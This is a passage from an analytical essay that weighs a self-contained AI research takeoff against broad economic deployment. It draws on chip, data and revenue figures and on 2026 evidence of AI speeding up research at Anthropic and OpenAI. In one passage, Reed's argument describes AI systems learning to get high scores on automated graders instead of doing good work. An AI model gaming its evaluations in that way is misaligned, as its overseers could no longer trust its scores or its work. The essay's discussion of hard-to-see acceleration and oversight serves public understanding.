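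Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion would persuade Zeiss to expand faster. But somebody would have to do the same for every other company in the chip supply chain, and he didn't expect that before 2029. These specialised manufacturers are failing to coordinate, which a government or a very rich company could in principle fix by placing orders early. Zeiss would need more workshops and skilled staff, but it could expand without shops, hospitals or insurers using AI.

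### When two companies have bought most of the chips

AI companies' stock of chips is already growing. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each will end the year with more than 5. He expects the whole world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029.

The two companies can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as they can outbid other buyers. Dylan Patel expects them to take 40 to 50 per cent of new capacity in 2027. To keep growing at their present rate, they would need 70 to 80 per cent in 2028, which he thinks they could get only by paying far more. Once they hold most of the world's chips, they can grow only about as fast as the total. He expects that total to exceed 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so adding another 95 gigawatts would raise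 it by less than half in a year. Newer chips do more with each watt, but the number of watts could no longer triple.

Ordinary investment in the chip industry could therefore keep AI research going at a good speed after the software gains had faded, but it probably couldn't keep research accelerating. Continued acceleration would require chip production to speed up too, and people who expect this usually expect robots to do much of the building.

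### The smallest build-out that would work

This is roughly the imagined desert city of robot factories, which Erdil found more plausible than a software-only singularity. He told Patel that the case for a feedback loop is much stronger if hardware grows along with software, and stronger still if real-world data collection grows too.

He thought one city would be too small because chip-making relies on a large network of suppliers that would have to double or triple in size. But those suppliers already exist, and most could expand without adopting AI. The smallest workable build-out might consist of chip factories, their equipment makers, power stations and some mines, even if a broader one would be more efficient.

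Erdil suspected that people imagine narrow routes to transformative AI because they expect regulators to block broad deployment. He thought they were generalising from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the gains from looser rules would be much smaller than the gains from AI. Besiroglu added that many Americans own homes or retirement savings that would rise in value, so there could be deep support for deployment.

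Events since then don't clearly favour either route. Dylan Patel said several American states were banning or pausing new data centres, or trying to make them pay their neighbours' taxes. Such rules raise the cost of using AI in offices, but they would do at least as much harm to a company that wanted to keep its chips for its own research.

### How fast factories could build factories

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough note, estimates how fast production could grow once AI directs it. In the first stage, AI systems watch human workers through cameras and microphones and tell them what to do next. Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which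 Forethought rounds to about 10.

This estimate is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they have the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. Some of their other advantages, such as a good location, can't spread to every firm. The stage looks very much like broad deployment, with AI giving instructions in factories and on building sites everywhere. But Forethought expects this stage to begin after AI has started to speed up its own research, and a company that only wanted chips could start with the factories that supply them.

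In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought has two ways of estimating how long the first doubling would take:

- American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value in new factories. Forethought expects abundant AI management to cut this to a year or less.
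- A robot that works day and night could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories and the cost of rushing raise this to between one and two years, and savings on human office work lower it to about one.

Both methods assume that AI can control a robot as well as a person controls their body, and the second also assumes that robots can already do every physical task. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

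Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar answer with much better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computers, and looks for the mix of industries that can reproduce itself fastest. In symbols, he wants the largest growth rate g for which

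x − Ax ≥ gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods that each uses up, including wear on its machines, and B gives the machines and buildings each needs per unit of output. The left side is what remains after production has used up its inputs. The right side is the new equipment that every industry needs in order to grow at rate g.

*Part 1* of his series estimates g at about 0.79 a year if factories run almost continuously, so output would double in ln 2/0.79 years, or ten and a half months. This assumes that robots cost $30,000 each and that there is no new technology apart from the automation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run only as much as they do today, output takes just over two years to double.

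Today's economy would need several years to get into that shape, because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Moorhouse interviewed him in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables describe what factories could do and leave out whether owners, voters or regulators would allow it.

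Binder's most useful result for the dispute over broad deployment is that the fastest-growing economy consists mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. He points out that its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. An industrial explosion would need AI and robots throughout heavy industry, which is far more than one company but leaves out most of the jobs people do. Binder also assumes AI that can already do all human cognitive work, so his results don't show whether companies need robots to develop such AI.

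### A solar panel that lasts a year

Binder found that energy was the slowest part to reproduce, so he designed a faster power system. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days. A stock of such panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, so it takes at least seven days to double.

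Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers make them sturdy enough to last decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, panels that last a year are good enough. Binder's thin-film design uses very little material and would generate the energy needed to build it in 10.4 days, including the energy to build overnight storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines.

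The factories need energy too, and fast growth makes this cost larger because the factories are always young and have not yet produced much. Binder's figures satisfy

λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

where λ is the growth rate per day. The second term in the brackets is the extra payback time due to the factories. The solution is a λ of 0.054, which means that the system doubles every 13 days. Delays in building the factories and processing materials raise this to 16. Across all his designs, with up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

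All of these figures assume there are enough robots. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials and are not yet made on a large scale. At around 100 terawatts, a few times the world's present power use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Binder thinks that iodine could come from seawater and that other designs could do without caesium. Epoch AI could think of no other public study that analyses a specific technology in this way with explicit assumptions about AI.

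Cheap power would help a company that already had the chips to use it. But chips and robots need much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder accepts that they may hold growth back more than energy does. One reader of *Part 1* thought that doubling the production of leading chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and another suspected that EUV machines in particular would be hard to scale up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build extra capacity early. He also admitted that a chip shortage might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

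I agree with the readers about the first few doublings. The tables date from 2017, before chip-makers used EUV machines in mass production. An industry can also be a tiny share of spending even when its customers have no other supplier, as with Zeiss's mirrors.

### Problems that turn up only in use

Chips may not be enough if AI systems learn only what they practise. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated research inside a data centre will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He credits Patel with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which systems improve because they work throughout the economy.

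Reed starts by observing that current systems do well at tasks they have practised and badly at others that look easier. Most work offers them little practice material. Code is the main exception, because programs are text and the internet contains an enormous number of them. For most other work, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better learning methods get more out of existing data, but they can't help where there is none.

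He then argues that a company couldn't invent the missing data. Automated researchers would have to score their own systems on tasks they did not understand, and the systems would learn to get high scores instead of doing good work. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He gives the example of software maintainers, who would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. He adds that some information doesn't exist until customers choose between real products, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply it.

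Erdil also told Patel that AI companies have relied on text that the whole economy spent about thirty years putting on the internet. He thought it would be very difficult to train a leading model on only 100 billion tokens. Companies also learn from their users, for instance when ChatGPT shows two answers and the user picks the better one. Still, the internet text already exists, so a company starting today doesn't have to wait for it to be written.

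Reed's argument is strongest for jobs such as running a large company or designing drones for a war, two of his own examples, and much weaker for AI research. An AI company has real research problems, code and experiments in-house, along with thousands of employees who can judge the results. If AI speeds up only AI research at first, the company can be the AI's first user.

He answers that researchers can't design a good general learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They do need variety, but it doesn't have to include the jobs the system will eventually do. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released video game that it had never seen and play it to the end. A company can run that test in a data centre. Success would not prove that the system could manage a hospital, but it would be good evidence that it could learn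 unfamiliar things.

### Practice without deployment

Simulated training works best where all the rules can be written into the simulator. A chess program can play itself millions of times because the rules determine who has won. A simulated office is harder to build, because somebody has to decide how its customers behave. If a language model plays the customers, the system being trained learns to please that model's simulated customers rather than real ones.

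Companies already pay for hand-made training environments. Mechanize, the startup that Erdil and Besiroglu founded, describes each one as a week's work for one engineer fixing one observed failure, which Reed cites as a sign of how slow the process is. But the American occupational survey that Epoch AI used lists only about 19,000 tasks. Building one environment for each would take about 400 years of engineers' time, or $200 million at $500,000 per engineer per year. Even a hundred environments per task would cost $20 billion, about as much as renting one to two gigawatts of chips for a year. Cost is therefore a weak objection. A stronger one is that the engineers may not know what good work looks like in these tasks, most of which they don't do themselves.

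A company could also buy the knowledge from those who have it. Signing up two firms in each of Binder's 402 industries would take about 800 contracts, and the company could then watch AI systems at work in each firm. Some firms would sell, but others would refuse to train a future competitor, and Reed thinks owners of such data have much more bargaining power than they realise. He also accepts that AI companies might take over industries one at a time, or recreate parts of the economy themselves, though he thinks this would be slow and expensive.

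Trials like these would put AI into most industries without most firms and workers noticing. Whether that counts as broad deployment depends partly on the definition, but it is much less than the very broad upgrading of technology and the economy that Besiroglu described. The trials would still take time, because even a company learning from a thousand building sites at once can't find out in a month whether a year-long project went well.

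### How customers pay for training

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, and Dylan Patel estimates that they pay $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt. They use some of the chips to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million for each megawatt that serves customers, which is enough to rent that megawatt and about three more.

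To cover the cost of all its chips, an AI company has to use a share c/R of them to serve customers, where c is the cost of a megawatt and R is the revenue from a megawatt that serves customers. With c at $12.5 million and R at $50 million, the share is a quarter. Dylan Patel says that AI companies have used about 40 per cent of their chips to serve customers, 50 per cent for research and 10 per cent to develop the final models. On his figures, the revenue from that 40 per cent pays for all the chips and leaves some money for salaries and expansion. If the cost per megawatt doubled to $25 million, half the chips would have to serve customers.

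None of these numbers come from audited accounts, and neither do his statements that Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might do so in the third. He puts the industry's capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027. Large public companies such as Microsoft and Amazon publish audited figures for past spending, but his totals also include forecasts and companies that publish much less.

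The revenue can come from fairly few customers. Meta was at one point rumoured to account for as much as a tenth of Anthropic's business, and Jane Street, a trading firm, is one of its largest customers. If employers spent $10,000 a year on AI for each of the world's roughly 30 million software developers, that alone would bring in $300 billion. This is about the scale of the "hundreds of billions" that Dylan Patel expects the leading AI companies to earn in 2027.

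That would not be enough for long. He expects capital spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028, including data centres and power. To bring in $3 trillion a year from developers alone, AI companies would have to charge $100,000 a year per developer, which is more than most developers earn. That much revenue has to come from many kinds of work, so as the build-out grows, more of the economy has to pay for it. Many firms have started to use AI, but they would have to spend far more on it.

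### Paying before the revenue arrives

Investors have paid for several years of AI research in advance. According to Dylan Patel, venture capital covered both companies' losses until early 2026, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta used profits from other businesses to pay for more than half of the computing power. So the loop could start before AI earned much money.

Investors could also pay for a short research explosion. Suppose a company with 5 gigawatts of computing capacity stopped serving customers for six months and used every chip for research. At $12.5 million a megawatt a year, the rent would be about $31 billion. The company would also give up about $50 billion in sales, if 40 per cent of its chips had been earning $50 million a megawatt a year. It might well raise that much if it could convince investors it was six months from a decisive lead.

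Dylan Patel thinks AI companies are already devoting a larger share of their chips to research. In an interview, he said that Anthropic had kept adding chips in the preceding months while its revenue growth slowed, which suggests that more of the new chips were going to research. He expects the share of chips serving customers to keep falling, even as each of those chips earns more. His interviewer worried about rules that delay the release of new models but let companies use them internally. Such rules would cut off revenue, but they could also lead a company to use its best systems only to develop their successors.

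A longer build-out needs far more money than one company's investors can provide. SemiAnalysis projects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, about $6 trillion of it from companies' own cash and $5 trillion from borrowing. Dylan Patel guessed that Meta, which has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent, might soon pay 8 per cent. Banks, home buyers and poor countries would then also pay more to borrow, so in a sense they would contribute to AI research without having deployed any AI.

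The interviewer roughly calculates that annual AI spending could approach $10 trillion by 2030, or a quarter to a third of today's American economy. The United States spent a larger share of its economy on the Second World War at the war's peak. A government that believed its survival was at stake could therefore fund the research loop without waiting for customers, though private lenders would probably want to see customers first.

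| Channel | What AI research needs | How much of the economy has to take part | Whether it already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | More factories, EUV machines, memory and power; robots as well if chip production is to keep accelerating | A long chain of suppliers, few of which have to use AI; most of heavy industry if robots do the building | The supply chain exists but takes years to expand. The robots do not exist. |
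| Data | Real problems to practise on, and reliable ways to judge the results | Mostly the AI companies themselves for AI research; a few firms in most industries for general ability | Plenty for programming and AI research, little for most other work |
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for a short burst of research, trillions for years of expansion | A few investors for the burst; customers in many industries, lenders worldwide or a government for the expansion | Enough for a burst. Expansion already relies on borrowing, and revenue is well below capital spending. |

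## What each view predicted and what has happened by late 2026

Existing chips, data and money could support a burst of AI research that leaves most industries unchanged. In March and April 2025, people who expected the research burst to come before broad deployment and people who expected the reverse made forecasts, which we can now check to see whether events are heading that way.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
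|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Erdil and Barnett | AI automates a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it can take over research. Growth in computing power drives AI progress more than AI's own research does. |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same, about five years sooner. OpenAI has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, and $500 billion would change his mind substantially. |
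| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in AI 2027 | AI assistants make a leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. |

Erdil and Besiroglu based their 2040s estimate on how often AI had gained major abilities and how much computing power each had required. They told Patel that AI had gained one about every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning. Each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. To do a remote worker's job, AI might also need to stay coherent over long projects, act independently and understand images and sound as people do. But they thought the world could afford only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase before data centres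 and chip factories took up a sizeable share of its output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more ability.

The count depends heavily on how one defines an ability. Patel objected that companies had taught existing models to reason with about 1 per cent of the computing power they had already used, and that teaching them to act independently might take as little. Besiroglu replied that the amount looked small only because years of work had come first.

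In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their forecasts for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario. If that pace had continued, the superhuman programmer they expected in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would have taken about 35 months and arrived in March 2028. But AI research seems to have sped up since then.

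### Sorting a medical scientist's tasks

Erdil and Barnett's forecast rests partly on their judgement that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The six, with the occupational survey's scores for their importance to the job in parentheses, were standardising drug dosages (82), teaching (78), writing papers (75), writing grant applications (75), conferring with health officials (67) and advising doctors (60). They did not include planning and directing studies (87).

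Weighting the tasks by importance makes little difference. The six tasks have 437 of the 1,092 points, or 40 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in a simple count. How each task is classified matters more. Planning a study looks at least as much like pure reasoning as conferring with officials does. Counting it with the six would bring the total to seven of the 14 tasks, including two of the five most important.

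In their wider sample of research occupations, the tasks that needed more than abstract reasoning required either complex computer use or physical presence. AI companies have since built agents that work on computers for hours at a time, so computer use is no longer the obstacle it was in March 2025. Few tasks in AI research require physical presence.

Besiroglu, talking to Patel, used Moravec's paradox to warn against reading too much into impressive test results. The paradox is that AI is often good at what people find hard, such as chess or advanced mathematics, and struggles with what they find easy, such as picking up a cup. His warning is fair, but the paradox also weakens the forecast that routine jobs will go first, because it suggests AI might well take over a mathematician's or programmer's tasks before a cleaner's.

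A later Epoch AI paper by different researchers, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), covers the occupation that matters most here. It divides the work of researchers at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, because the national survey describes their work too vaguely to be useful. The tasks fall into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a score from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

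Epoch AI calls its scores quite subjective. Even so, OpenAI has used the list, and Anthropic the scale, to describe their own research.

### Twice the pace at one company

The newest evidence about AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main conclusion is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

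By the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If both central estimates are right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

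This counts against Erdil and Barnett's forecast about what would drive progress. When Patel told Erdil in April 2025 about a researcher who said AI saved him 24 to 36 hours a week on unfamiliar topics, Erdil replied that he saw no such acceleration in the data. He may well have been right then, but the data have since changed. METR's result is not evidence of a software-only singularity, however, because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. Steady growth in computing power may account for much of the progress, with AI speeding it up further.

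The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate may drop because Anthropic started behind and was catching up, which would produce a burst of progress even if the industry's best models were improving only slightly faster than before. Another possible reason is that Anthropic gets more out of AI than its rivals do.

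METR also warns that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it. But Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to models trained to reason. Those models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so the baseline already included one large advance that people had made.

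The choice of tests may matter as much as the choice of dates. METR says the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on real work. Erdil had made the same complaint to Patel about METR's own tests, whose tasks must be compact and clearly scored, unlike most real research in his view. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and independent computer work than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He considers programming more important for starting a feedback loop. If he is right, an index that leans towards programming is a fairly good guide to progress towards that loop, even though it is a poor guide to AI in general.

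Readers can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

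Anthropic has committed in its safety policy to treat an acceleration as a warning sign if the pace reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Days before METR's report, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reading is reasonable, but a central estimate of 1.9 with an interval that starts at 1.5 can't establish that the pace has doubled. AI also accounts for only part of the increase.

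AI 2027 has done better in 2026 than its grading for 2025 suggested. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. That comparison needs adjusting because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, while METR measured improvement from all sources. If algorithms accounted for half of progress before the acceleration, AI would have had to make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times its earlier rate. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027, so on this assumption progress was roughly on the scenario's schedule in October.

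### More code than progress

Other figures from inside the AI companies are more dramatic, but they mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. In a filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026. Over the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

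A 45-fold increase in code is compatible with a doubling of the pace. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a partial improvement helps a whole process, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that went on the improved part and s is how many times faster that part has become. If half of AI research was writing code, and code now takes a forty-fifth of the time, the whole process goes 1.96 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2. Further acceleration would have to come from the other half.

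The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was producing so much code at Anthropic that human review had become the bottleneck. The volume of code also exaggerates its value, since people ask for less important programs when programs are easy to produce. According to an earlier figure, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant AI more than doubled what an individual researcher could do.

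Employees' own estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

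Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more systematic. The company used its own models to rate its research work on Epoch AI's scale, based on internal messages and documents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

The index supports the self-contained view about which comes first, because very few workplaces can have changed so much in six months. It is weaker evidence about speed, because it counts tasks that Claude leads whether or not they were holding up a project. The company that makes Claude also chose the index's method, and outsiders can't see the records.

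The work people still do may now limit the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study that found that, by August, agents under employees' direction worked six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the next spring. Better AI could ease this bottleneck by needing less supervision, or worsen it by producing more for people to read.

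OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

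OpenAI also used a program to judge how often its agents succeeded. Over the preceding six months, more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents' output included very little high-level planning. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had many more chips by then. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

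OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents faster than its other teams did. Everyone at the company presumably has much the same tools, so comparing its teams avoids some of the problems of comparing an AI company with a hospital or a builder. The difference suggests that AI research is unusually well suited to automation, but researchers who build a tool may also be better at using it.

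### Adoption in the rest of the economy

Outside the AI companies, many people use AI but its effects are harder to find. According to a figure cited by Anthropic, 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months.

In the Census figures, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If adoption follows the same kind of S-curve as electric motors and all firms eventually adopt AI, that rise implies a b of roughly 0.38 a year, compared with 0.14 for motors. At that rate, half of firms would use AI a little over three years later. That would be fast by historical standards but slow compared with the changes inside Anthropic. The Census also counts a firm whose staff occasionally draft letters with AI the same as one that has reorganised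 around it, so its figures are a generous measure of adoption.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey relies on managers' unaudited reports, and firms often spend money on a new technology before they earn anything from it. Profits may be lagging because firms haven't yet changed how they work, as happened with the first electric motors.

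Programming is a good place to look for deeper effects because AI does so much of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap between tasks and results also appears outside the AI companies. Releasing software requires testing, design and a decision to publish, and people download it only if they want it.

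So far, these studies give little support to the forecast that AI would visibly transform ordinary work first, but they don't refute it. Erdil and Barnett predicted that widespread automation would come before AI could fully take over research, and Anthropic's figure for fully autonomous research is still zero. Most firms could yet catch up before that figure reaches 100 per cent. The forecast looks weaker if partial automation is enough to speed up AI research a great deal, as METR's assessment suggests. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* also states in a note that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation.

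The geography of AI adoption gives the broad view a little more support. Anthropic's index of how much people use its Claude chatbot, relative to the working-age population, is 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada and 0.27 for India. Adoption is therefore broadest in rich countries, where Erdil expected the fastest growth to start. However, the index covers only one company's product and doesn't measure whether most industries use AI productively.

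### Mathematics and laboratory work

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a human mathematician. He found this remarkable, given how much the models knew. Besiroglu added that the models could solve neatly isolated problems but were poor at judging which directions were promising.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A proof of someone else's conjecture isn't a new concept, so the manuscripts don't automatically meet Erdil's test. Mathematicians will need time to judge how many contain ideas worth reusing. But the manuscripts are hard to reconcile with the view that AI was many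 years away from useful mathematical research.

The results favour the self-contained view, because AI reached this point without first spreading through the economy. But they come from mathematics, the field best suited to work done inside a data centre. Mathematicians need no samples, customers or clinical trials, and an AI system can use Lean to check a proof immediately, while drug researchers have no comparable way to check their work.

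The best comparison for laboratory work is a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology procedures, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that manual skill and equipment matter as much as reasoning in much of science. But the trial doesn't show what AI can do for experienced biologists, who already have the manual skills, and its models were more than a year older than the one that wrote the mathematics. Even a trial with better models would only test how well AI instructs people, while a research explosion in biology would probably depend on robots as well.

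AI research is in between. It requires experiments that take time, but they run on computers and usually produce a number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than finding one, but in most other sciences even that requires physical work.

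AI has also beaten expectations on the length of tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Patel cited METR's estimate that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from about an hour in early 2025 to 16 hours in mid-2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, about a year early. Erdil's objection to the tasks themselves still applies, since METR has to choose tasks it can score.

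### Speed, warning and the lead of one company

The two views imply very different amounts of time to react. Erdil and Barnett advised people to plan for AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the first doubling of the pace took a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings fit into one more year.

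That is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of progress. Improvements may get harder to find, or experiments may run short of chips. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that people still do could also limit the overall speedup, unless AI takes them over too. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it said it had changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

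If broad deployment comes first, the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected would warn the public. The public also gets some warning in the AI 2027 scenario, where by late 2026 junior programmers are struggling to find work and thousands of people protest in Washington. At Anthropic, the share of junior staff among technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Outsiders could easily miss such a change, and AI may not be the only cause, because the company was growing quickly and changing in other ways.

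If a takeoff is self-contained, the best evidence of it is inside the AI companies. METR's assessment included several models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 with its latest internal models and 1.7 without them. Zvi argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If specialists were surprised, voters and legislators are unlikely to notice an acceleration in time without regular disclosure.

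A warning also helps only if somebody can act on it, and OpenAI's experience shows that a partial pause may slow AI less than it appears to. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced unreleased model, because of concerns about its hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of the chips to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI sensibly concludes that plans to slow AI down should also cover what happens to the chips.

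A company's lead could grow quickly if its own AI does the research. If two companies are level and only one doubles its pace, after a year it is ahead by what used to be a year's progress. Even if both double their pace, a rival six months behind trails by twice as much progress as before. McCandlish's explanation for the redactions suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows something valuable that other companies don't. It also implies that those companies could copy it, and researchers who change jobs could take it with them.

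Broad deployment would spread the advantage more widely. Customers would own much of the data that AI needed, suppliers would sell to several AI companies, and competitors could observe released products. A company could still have a large lead, but it would need many other firms to keep it.

### What would show a self-contained takeoff under way

The most useful measurement would remove the effect of additional chips. A company could report every few months how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount kept halving in less and less time while the research budget for chips stayed flat, better software would be driving the acceleration. The tests of ability should include long, messy projects that experts have to judge, because AI is most likely to look good on easily checked tasks.

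Reports on automation would be more informative if they gave separate figures for each stage of research. If the share of tasks led by AI rose from 26 to 60 per cent, that might mean only that agents write and test more code. A rise in AI's share of deciding what to try and which results to pursue would be more significant, especially if people also had to intervene less often. Epoch AI warns that even a good list of tasks could eventually mislead, because AI systems might not do research the way people do. For instance, they might never need to write a memo for their colleagues.

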